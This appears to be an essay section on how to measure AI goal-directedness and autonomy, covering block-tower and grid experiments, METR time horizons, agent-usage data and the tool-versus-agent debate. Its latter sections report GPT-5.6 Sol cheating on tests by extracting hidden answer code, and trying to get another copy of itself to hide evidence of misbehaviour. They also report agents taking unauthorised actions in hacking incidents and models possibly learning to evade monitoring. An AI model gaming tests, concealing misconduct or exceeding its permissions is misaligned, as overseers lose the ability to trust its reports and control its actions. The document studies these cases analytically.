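In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's ability to measure blocks would give 17 cm. The model's towers average 16 cm, halfway between the two, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A less capable model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

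In the experiments, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high and each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful model would measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues first asked eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate a block's height, which showed how accurate they could be. They then set larger tasks in which measuring was only the first step. All eight models took fewer measurements in these tasks, and most built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so.

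Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests the researchers were measuring something fairly stable. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told their answer didn't matter.

All eight models are now old, and the study left out "reasoning" models because they often made up the results of their own actions. The method also assumes that a small task requires less persistence than a large one. If a model was already careless when it only had to estimate a height, Everitt and colleagues would have underestimated its ability and overestimated its goal-directedness. They note that the models may instead have skipped measurements because developers trained them to be brief. In that case, a model that hurries might be balancing two goals rather than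 weakly pursuing one.

In a later experiment, a model was drawn towards something that was no use to it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid visible as text. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and ones with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

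The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when there was no key. Perhaps the model picks up keys because they are usually useful in the puzzles people write about, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

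Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal activity where it represented itself and the goal. The probes recovered a rough map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A wrong move can come from a wrong map rather than the lack of a goal, just as someone who walks to the wrong platform can still be trying to catch the train. A test that records only movements can't distinguish the two.

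### Does the answer depend on the observer?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every such test depends on the tester's choices. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions, which concern a system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and its ability to adapt. They call the choices needed to apply these conditions a reference frame, and argue that each condition can hold in one frame and fail in another.

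The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person feels her way with a stick, which can count as part of her or as part of her surroundings. The source of an action also depends on which causes the tester includes in the model. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if varying its output with its input is enough, but not if its rule has to change.

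Goals are the hardest property to test for. A broken thermostat that always sends the command for 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of sending that command. Abel and colleagues add that one could even credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Formally, any behaviour is consistent with indifference to every outcome, because if all outcomes are equally good, every action is a best action. The tester therefore needs a further principle to exclude silly goals, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary.

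*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition in particular, and also finds problems with looking for goals inside a model.

The tests can still be useful even though their results depend on where we draw the boundary. Speed is also relative to a frame. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and perhaps 205 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are objective. Once somebody has drawn the boundary around the box on the wall, the thermostat fails the heater test and the learning controller passes it. Anyone who repeats the test with the same boundary should get the same result.

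Some frames are better than others. Saying that a rock wants to look like a rock predicts nothing that its weight and shape don't already predict. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's approach could help us choose, by favoring frames that predict or explain more. The choice also depends on the purpose of the test. A householder who wants to know whether the heating will cope with a wiring fault tonight should leave the designers out of the frame, because they won't be there. But a safety regulator who wants to know why a whole range of thermostats has the same fault should include them.

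Kenton and colleagues give an example of how a relative test can help. Some researchers had proposed a recommendation system that would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. They expected this to remove the system's incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers would probably build the model from records of earlier users, and those records would reflect how recommendations had changed people's opinions. If people reacted differently, the records, the model and eventually the recommendations would be different. By the causal test, the system could therefore be influencing its users in a goal-directed way. That conclusion depends on which variables the researchers include, but it identifies a possible flaw in the design.

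Frame-dependence rules out a test that sorts all machines into agents and tools once and for all, but the tests can still show whether a particular system, with a stated boundary, pursues a particular outcome.

### Whose goal is it?

Even a perfect test of this kind would not show whether a system was pursuing a goal itself or being steered by someone else, which matters for the difference between an autonomous system and a tool. In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the experimenters could steer the triangle through any sequence of moves. The test counts a straight path to a balloon as an agent's path even if the experimenter planned all of it.

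Kenton and colleagues run into the same difficulty with a robot that helps a person get what she wants. The robot has to infer her preferences from what she does. Because the two share a goal, the method treats all their decisions as those of a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it. But even a method that counted two agents wouldn't show that the goal was the person's and the robot had only adopted it.

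Wilson and colleagues use a different measure, called empowerment, which is how much a system's actions can determine what it will observe next. A robot at a junction with four corridors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, since log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2. If all four corridors lead to the same room, it has none. A night guard with keys to every room in a museum has as much empowerment there as the museum's owner, but he uses it for the owner's purposes.

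Everitt and colleagues say they measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, not any goals the models might have acquired in training. So a completely obedient tool could get a perfect score.

A tester can get somewhat closer by changing the instructions. MacDermott and colleagues note that when a system takes instructions, the tester has to treat the instruction as part of the goal. Suppose an agent builds a website for one bakery in the morning and for its rival in the afternoon, and does both equally well. The goal that best predicts its behavior over the day is to do whatever its user asks. A tool would behave this way, but so would a freelance web designer who chose her job because she enjoys it. To tell the two cases apart, the tester would have to give both the agent and the designer a good reason to stop, such as evidence that one of the bakeries is a front for fraud,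 and then find out whether a refusal came from their own values or from a rule that someone else had imposed.

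## How autonomous are the systems in use in 2026?

By November 2026, AI agents could complete, without help, some software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. They had much less of the other properties that an autonomous system might need. Most started work only when a person, a schedule or some outside event triggered them, and their parameters didn't change with experience. Some broke rules while pursuing their tasks, which shows that they could choose their own means but not that they chose their aims.

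### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced one of the most widely cited measures of unsupervised work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It has a model attempt each task several times, running in a loop as a coding agent does, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the professionals take, that METR expects the model to complete in half its attempts.

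To find that length, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the time people need for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR (2026) puts *h* at 11 hours 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's data, gives the same model an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.6, which gives the model a 93% chance of completing a ten-minute task. The 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% horizon for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

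METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, however long they take in total, whereas a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

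The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's reliability can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 61 hours, partly because METR had only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

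A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its performance improves. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of a later model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were harder to interpret, because Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts.

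| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting the attempts as failures underrates a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most here. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

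In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months.

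Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and results that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work to calculate that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

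Part of this gap arises because the two sides time different people. METR's human testers know little about a task beforehand, so METR compares them with new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project might finish the same task in a tenth of the time. But even a tenfold correction would leave Naam's gap at threefold or fourfold, so an agent that can finish a week-long test task may still need help with a much shorter task at work.

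### Latitude in practice

METR leaves its agents to work alone, whereas in ordinary use people decide how closely to watch them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and nearly a million actions by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models. It timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

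The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 45 minutes in January 2026, up from about 25 minutes in October 2025. The increase was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it came partly from users trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

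Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be right, but the turn lengths are weak evidence for it, because many turns are short only because the request is small, such as renaming a variable. Anthropic also compares its longest turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that METR's figure is how long the work would take a human, while its own is elapsed time.

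People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for problems, ready to step in.

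On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of its stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, although it could have chosen one itself. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

In the wider sample of agents, people appeared to be involved in 73% of actions. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time.

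Claude also rated how independently each agent acted, on a scale from 1 to 10. Automatic checks on whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0, and sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6. Such high scores for routine tasks make sense if the scale measures operational autonomy, which a thermostat also has.

The study's data end in early 2026, and people may have given newer models more freedom since then. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

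### Research on AI itself

AI companies make their boldest claims about autonomy when they describe AI's role in their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The figure depends on how Anthropic defines "led" and on the judgement of its own models, which it used to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

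OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. "Intern" is a fair name, because people still direct the system and set the company's research priorities, and it often needs help. According to the news site Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

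METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though it considers that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

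This acceleration doesn't require much autonomy, because a tool can speed up people's work while they still decide what to do. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. The benchmark index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate progress in research as a whole. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

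Outside researchers tested whether agents can handle the less well-defined parts of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they show that an agent can do all the engineering unaided and still fail to produce research that experts accept.

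METR found a similar weakness in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning helps less with such tasks, because a computer can't check whether, for example, a research direction is worth a year's work.

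An agent can have poor judgement and still be autonomous, since people often choose foolish projects for themselves. But poor judgement gives researchers a good reason to keep choosing the agents' projects, so the agents have few chances to show whether they could set their own direction.

### Agents without a task

A time horizon measures what an agent can do once somebody has given it a task. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) examines what a system does when nobody has given it one. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and covers seven areas, including memory, use of the environment and goal formation. Presgraves scored six products separately for when they were working with a user and when they were idle.

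| System | Average score while working | Average score while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes, a task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus, a task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

A system can reach level 4 while idle only if it passes the "idle-gap test". The tester removes every prompt, scheduled start and outside event, then checks whether the system's own internal state still leads it to do anything. Airi was the only system that passed. ChatGPT can research topics overnight and Claude Code can run jobs on a schedule, but both would stop if somebody deleted the schedule.

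Airi's result is poor evidence because Presgraves built Airi and was the only person who scored the systems. Presgraves had also used Airi for about eleven months but scored the other five systems mainly from documentation. The low idle scores for the task agents are more believable, because an ordinary program calls the model only when there is something to respond to, and the model computes nothing the rest of the time.

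Any program that runs by itself needs something to keep it going, so the test also has to cover programs triggered by a clock. Presgraves doesn't count "post a quote every hour" as self-directed, because the result is predictable from the rule. But a program that wakes up regularly and chooses what to do based on its internal state at that moment can pass. That distinction is reasonable, but it means a developer could make many agents pass by running the same model in an endless loop, without changing its abilities or its aims, if it has any.

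In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider ran agents continuously, with a lasting memory and their own earlier output as feedback, but without a task. In 18 runs with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, each agent followed one of three patterns. Some planned and carried out projects, some methodically investigated their own thinking, and some developed theories about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every run.

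So a language model doesn't need an assigned task to produce organised activity. It is harder to say whether the activity shows a goal. Developers train models to complete projects, and the training text contains many stories about machines that wonder what they are. A model with no instructions may simply be repeating familiar patterns, like the agent that picked up a useless key. The consistency within some models fits this explanation, but it would also fit a stable interest, like that of a woman who plays the piano whenever she has a free hour.

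Experimenters could better distinguish a desire to pursue a project from a habit of starting projects by putting obstacles in an agent's way. If somebody locks the piano, a woman who really wants to play may look for the key or visit a friend who has a piano. A researcher could similarly interrupt an agent's project, offer it an easier task and remove the tool it was using. An agent that found another way back to the project in many different situations would show more than a habit of starting projects.

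### Memory and learning

After a year, the new hire in METR's comparison would know which colleague to ask, which instructions are out of date and which mistakes she tends to make. An agent built on a language model normally learns none of this from its work, because the model's parameters stay fixed.

Products make up for this by saving text. ChatGPT can store facts about a user and refer to earlier conversations, and a coding agent can read a file of notes about a project at the start of each session. If an agent notes that a command has changed, it can avoid using the old one the next day, but only if the product keeps the note and shows it to the model at the right time.

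Presgraves gave Claude Code a score of 1 for memory and continuity while working and ChatGPT a score of 2, which on this scale means little more than storing things when prompted or according to fixed rules. Hermes does more, running a nightly "self-improvement" cycle, but the cycle starts at a set time and follows a set procedure.

Notes work well for facts but less well for skills. A tennis player can write down "bend your knees", but reading the note won't give her a good serve. Similarly, an agent may learn from its notes to test a certain part of a program without getting any better at guessing where errors are likely. Notes can also preserve mistakes. An agent that wrongly concludes that a test is broken may write this down and skip the test for months.

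Developers can train a new model on records of what agents did, and that model could learn a skill from their experience. But the developers choose the records and decide which behaviour to reward, and they usually release a different model to everyone rather than the agents whose actions were recorded. This is far from the months or years of continuous learning that Silver and Sutton hope for.

Memory matters for goals as well as competence. An agent with no record of last month can't revise a long-term aim in light of what happened then. A file of notes could supply that record and even include the agent's aims. But a user who can edit the file can also change what the agent takes its aims to be, without giving it any reason.

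### Forbidden means and assigned aims

In 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, including in several high-profile hacking incidents that The Indian Express mentions. These actions are good evidence that some agents choose means that nobody approved, but they don't settle whether the agents also chose their aims. Many people would see them as the clearest sign of autonomy so far, since a tool isn't supposed to disobey.

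Suppose a dispatcher tells a courier to deliver a parcel within 20 minutes, and the courier takes a shortcut through a pedestrian zone. The courier has broken a rule that the dispatcher cares about, perhaps more than the deadline, but was still trying to deliver the parcel on time for the dispatcher. If the dispatcher had cancelled the delivery, the courier would have had no reason to enter the pedestrian zone.

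GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating looks much the same. When it extracted an expected answer from hidden code, it produced what the test seemed to reward by a method the task didn't allow. Sol was more flexible than the defective code at Knight Capital, which repeated an error, because Sol found a method that suited the particular task. It therefore scores higher on choosing its means, but nothing in such a case suggests that it had any goal other than passing.

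METR wanted Sol to solve the problem, and the test was only a way to check whether it had. If Sol cheats whenever it can, the goal that best predicts its behaviour is to get a high score, which no user requested. Sol may not have invented that goal, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and developers who use an imperfect test can train a model to aim for the score without meaning to. In that case, neither the user, the developers nor the model would have chosen the goal.

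Unclear instructions may also explain some apparent disobedience, since METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Testers can check this by stating the limits plainly and providing an honest method that works just as well. If the agent then stops cheating, it was probably breaking the rules only to achieve its assigned aim. If it keeps breaking them in ways that make it worse at the task, testers have reason to look for some other aim.

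Concealment is harder to interpret. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. An agent could do this because discovery would make it fail its task, just as the courier might lie about the route. It could also do it to protect an aim that it expected people to remove. A single incident fits both explanations, and we could tell them apart only if the agent kept hiding things after the task was over or when discovery couldn't affect the result.

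Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because monitoring that caught it would probably also have caught a model that was systematically seeking power. But METR warned that if a later model misbehaved much less, that might be because it had learned to avoid detection.

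## Does a capable tool stay a tool?

A language model only produces text for somebody to read unless a program carries out its commands, so developers can keep even a very capable model as a tool. But turning it into an agent takes little work, and people often prefer a system that does a job for them to one that gives them advice. Researchers have argued about whether to turn tools into agents since long before language models existed.

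### Sliders or assistants

In 1997, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated what software should do for its users. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debate.

Shneiderman wanted software that lets people see everything and act on it themselves. He coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at things, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can undo it. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity, and users moved sliders to remove films that were, for example, too long. In a similar display of 4,700 young offenders, he noticed odd lines of dots, which he first took for a bug. They turned out to be groups of people the police had brought in on the same day in drug raids. Shneiderman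 doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person would notice.

Maes wanted software that people could delegate to. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she wouldn't fix it, because she would rather spend her time on other things. She used "agent" for a program that knows its user's habits, takes the initiative, adapts as the user's interests change, and keeps running while the user does something else. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, lower the price only at the end of a two-month period, and go no lower than $9.

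Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called the two approaches complementary, since people need a good interface for whatever they don't delegate. She also said that users must understand what an agent does and must never feel out of control, and Shneiderman agreed. He accepted software that adapts without the user seeing it, as a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture, as long as the user can still predict what will happen.

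They differed more on responsibility. Shneiderman feared that calling programs "intelligent" and "autonomous" would encourage people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators caused. Maes thought people should be responsible for their agents, but saw no reason to treat agents differently from other software.

Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph them as they spoke, and almost every picture was blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind them. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and gave the rest to the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer. Maes had deliberately chosen jobs for agents in which such mistakes would do little harm. For example, a Kasbah agent that negotiated badly might sell a CD for $9 when somebody would have paid $12.

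### A route planner as the model of safe AI

Fifteen years later, people were arguing about the same choice in a case where mistakes might be catastrophic. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute expected a machine far more intelligent than people to reshape the world to maximise some goal, and it wanted to find a goal that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such a machine at over 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked its design. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

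Karnofsky proposed building "tool AI" instead, with Google Maps as his model. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it. He described a tool and an agent as programs with two steps each, of which the first is the same:

1. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data.
2. The tool explains the calculation to the user, including the likely results and other good options. The agent carries out the action.

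Programmers can choose the tool's version of the second step whenever that step is separate from the first, as Karnofsky believed it was in nearly all software. He distinguished a tool from an "oracle", which he understood as a machine with goals of its own that people confine to answering questions. In his view, a tool needs no confinement because it isn't trying to achieve anything and has no reason to deceive anyone.

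Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that both steps are harder than they sound. A planner can't score every possible action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, researchers took about 30 years to write a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A tool that planned better than people would have to invent its own methods, and its suggestions would depend on those methods as well as on the quantity it was maximising.

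People may also be unable to check a tool's explanation. When Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its reason is a search through billions of possible continuations of the game. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for producing a cancer cure, doctors might have no way to check that it would work. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, adds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a summary could leave out the one drawback people would care about, and that users check less as they come to trust a tool.

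Designers might respond by scoring explanations according to how users react to them, but a harmful explanation can then score well. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that they will soon die whatever they do. The user kills themselves in despair. The disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing, so the answer gets a high score. This program only displays text, but because it selects the text for its effect on the reader, displaying it is a way of acting. Karnofsky's design avoids this failure because it scores the actions it recommends rather than its explanations, but he doesn't say what rule would decide which facts an explanation includes.

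Yudkowsky also denied that most software gives advice. A computer moves data around in its memory without prompting the user for permission, and a car applies stability control in a skid without suggesting it to the driver first. People overestimate how often software asks for their input because they notice only the parts that do. He seems to be right, and his examples suggest that programmers let software act on its own whenever asking the user would be more trouble than it was worth.

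### From a prediction to an action

Karnofsky's two programs differ by a single instruction, which can be a small addition to a language model. A model trained on text can predict what a competent assistant would do next. Suppose a user wants to move Thursday's dental appointment to Friday. At first, the model only prints its prediction, "check Friday's calendar", and the user decides whether to follow it.

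Now a programmer adds a short program that carries out each step the model predicts, appends the result to the text and prompts the model for the next step.

| Round | The model predicts | The program does this | Result added to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check Friday's calendar | Opens the calendar | Free from 10:00 |
| 2 | Request 10:00 from the dentist | Sends the request | 10:00 is taken, 11:30 is free |
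| 3 | Book 11:30 | Sends the booking | Confirmed |
| 4 | The task is finished | Stops | None |

The model is the same in both cases, but the user no longer has to be there. If the user had followed each suggestion by hand and typed in what happened, the model would have received the same text and could have made the same predictions.

The program adds three things. The first is action, since the system now changes the calendar and the dentist's bookings. Karnofsky's agent also acts, but in his description the data stay fixed, so it would have requested 10:00 and stopped. The second is feedback, because each result becomes part of the data for the next prediction. The third is persistence, which let the system book 11:30 after its first request failed.

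Feedback can make long jobs much more likely to succeed. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and each works 95% of the time. A program that runs through a fixed list without checking the results finishes the job correctly with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If it detects every failure and retries the step once, each step works with probability 1 − 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 0.9975, and the whole job succeeds about 95% of the time. Real agents gain less, because they miss some failures and tend to repeat the same mistake.

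The aim of moving the appointment came from the user, and the program didn't add one of its own. If the first line of text had been a request to cancel the appointment, the same model and program would have cancelled it. No part of the loop checks whether the user should see a dentist.

However, predictions can introduce an aim that the user never supplied. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could imitate agents after training only to predict text. If the text so far reads like the record of a dishonest salesman, a good prediction of the next step is something dishonest, and the program will carry it out. The system would be pursuing an aim that nobody chose, but one that came from people's writing about salesmen and would disappear if the text changed.

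### Why people take themselves out

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described routinely turning tools into autonomous systems. The administrator would write a program that answered a question and, once its answers were reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this safely had taken long experience and many errors, and the programs still caused surprises.

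Branwen argues that economic pressure will produce the same result almost everywhere. (His title is a figure of speech, since it is the users who want agents.) His argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a model takes 30 seconds to propose a step and a person takes 30 seconds to approve it. Removing the person makes the work twice as fast. If a better model needs only three seconds, removing the person makes the work 11 times as fast, since each step then takes three seconds instead of 33. So the better the tool gets, the more speed its user gives up by staying in charge of each step.

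People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the opposing person made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare openings for the program.

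Speed matters less in other kinds of work. A surgeon who spends 30 seconds considering a program's advice before a three-hour operation loses almost nothing, and the patient may gain a lot. Chess also has an undisputed measure of success, so everyone can see when the person has become a handicap, but there is no such measure for choosing between two job applicants.

Branwen's second argument is that agents also learn better. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0 and 100 °C a glue fails. A system that chooses its own tests can start at 50 and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs seven tests. A system limited to tests at random temperatures would typically need more than a hundred. Branwen adds that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should never do worse.

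That doesn't show that the finished system has to be an agent. Karnofsky had already suggested that a tool could list the data it needed and let people collect them. This would be easy for seven glue tests but impossible for the millions of games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. However, those games took place inside a computer, and the resulting program could show a player the move it rated highest. A system can therefore learn by acting and still serve as a tool afterwards. Branwen also counts it as an action when a neural network selects which part of an image to examine. In that sense nearly all good AI has some agency, but not the kind that Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

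### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needs a single general agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which AI consists of many services, each doing a bounded job. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, while others develop new services as people ask for them. Together they could do everything a general agent could, but none would pursue a goal across all these tasks. Agents would be among the products available, but progress in AI would not depend on them.

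Translation is Drexler's example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. A translator benefits from knowing a lot about the world, because the right word often depends on what a sentence is about, but its task is still only to translate.

Drexler also answers the worry about manipulative advice by distinguishing advice that a system chooses for its results from predictions of what would happen if the client took each option. In an invented example, a strict diet takes off 8 kg if followed, but only 25% of clients would follow it. A moderate diet takes off 5 kg, and 60% would follow it. A system that chooses its advice for the average result recommends the moderate diet, since 0.6 × 5 = 3 kg is more than 0.25 × 8 = 2 kg. If it could get 80% of clients to follow the strict diet by exaggerating the dangers of being overweight, the average would rise to 6.4 kg, so it would exaggerate.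 A system that only predicts the effect of each diet on someone who follows it reports 8 kg and 5 kg, and has no incentive to frighten people.

Drexler sees less commercial pressure towards agents than Branwen does. He argues that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that people can guide and monitor fast automated research without taking part in every step. But he accepts that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons, and that powerful services could make dangerous agents easier to build. In a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says he takes for granted that concerns about agents are important.

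The industry has only partly followed Drexler's picture. Companies built single models that can translate, write code and give medical advice, instead of a separate system for each job. But a broad model can still do bounded jobs, such as translating a letter for one person and checking a spreadsheet for another, without carrying anything over from the first job to the second. The way people call the model keeps each job bounded, and a developer can remove that boundary with the same short program that booked the dentist.

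### Choosing how much to hand over

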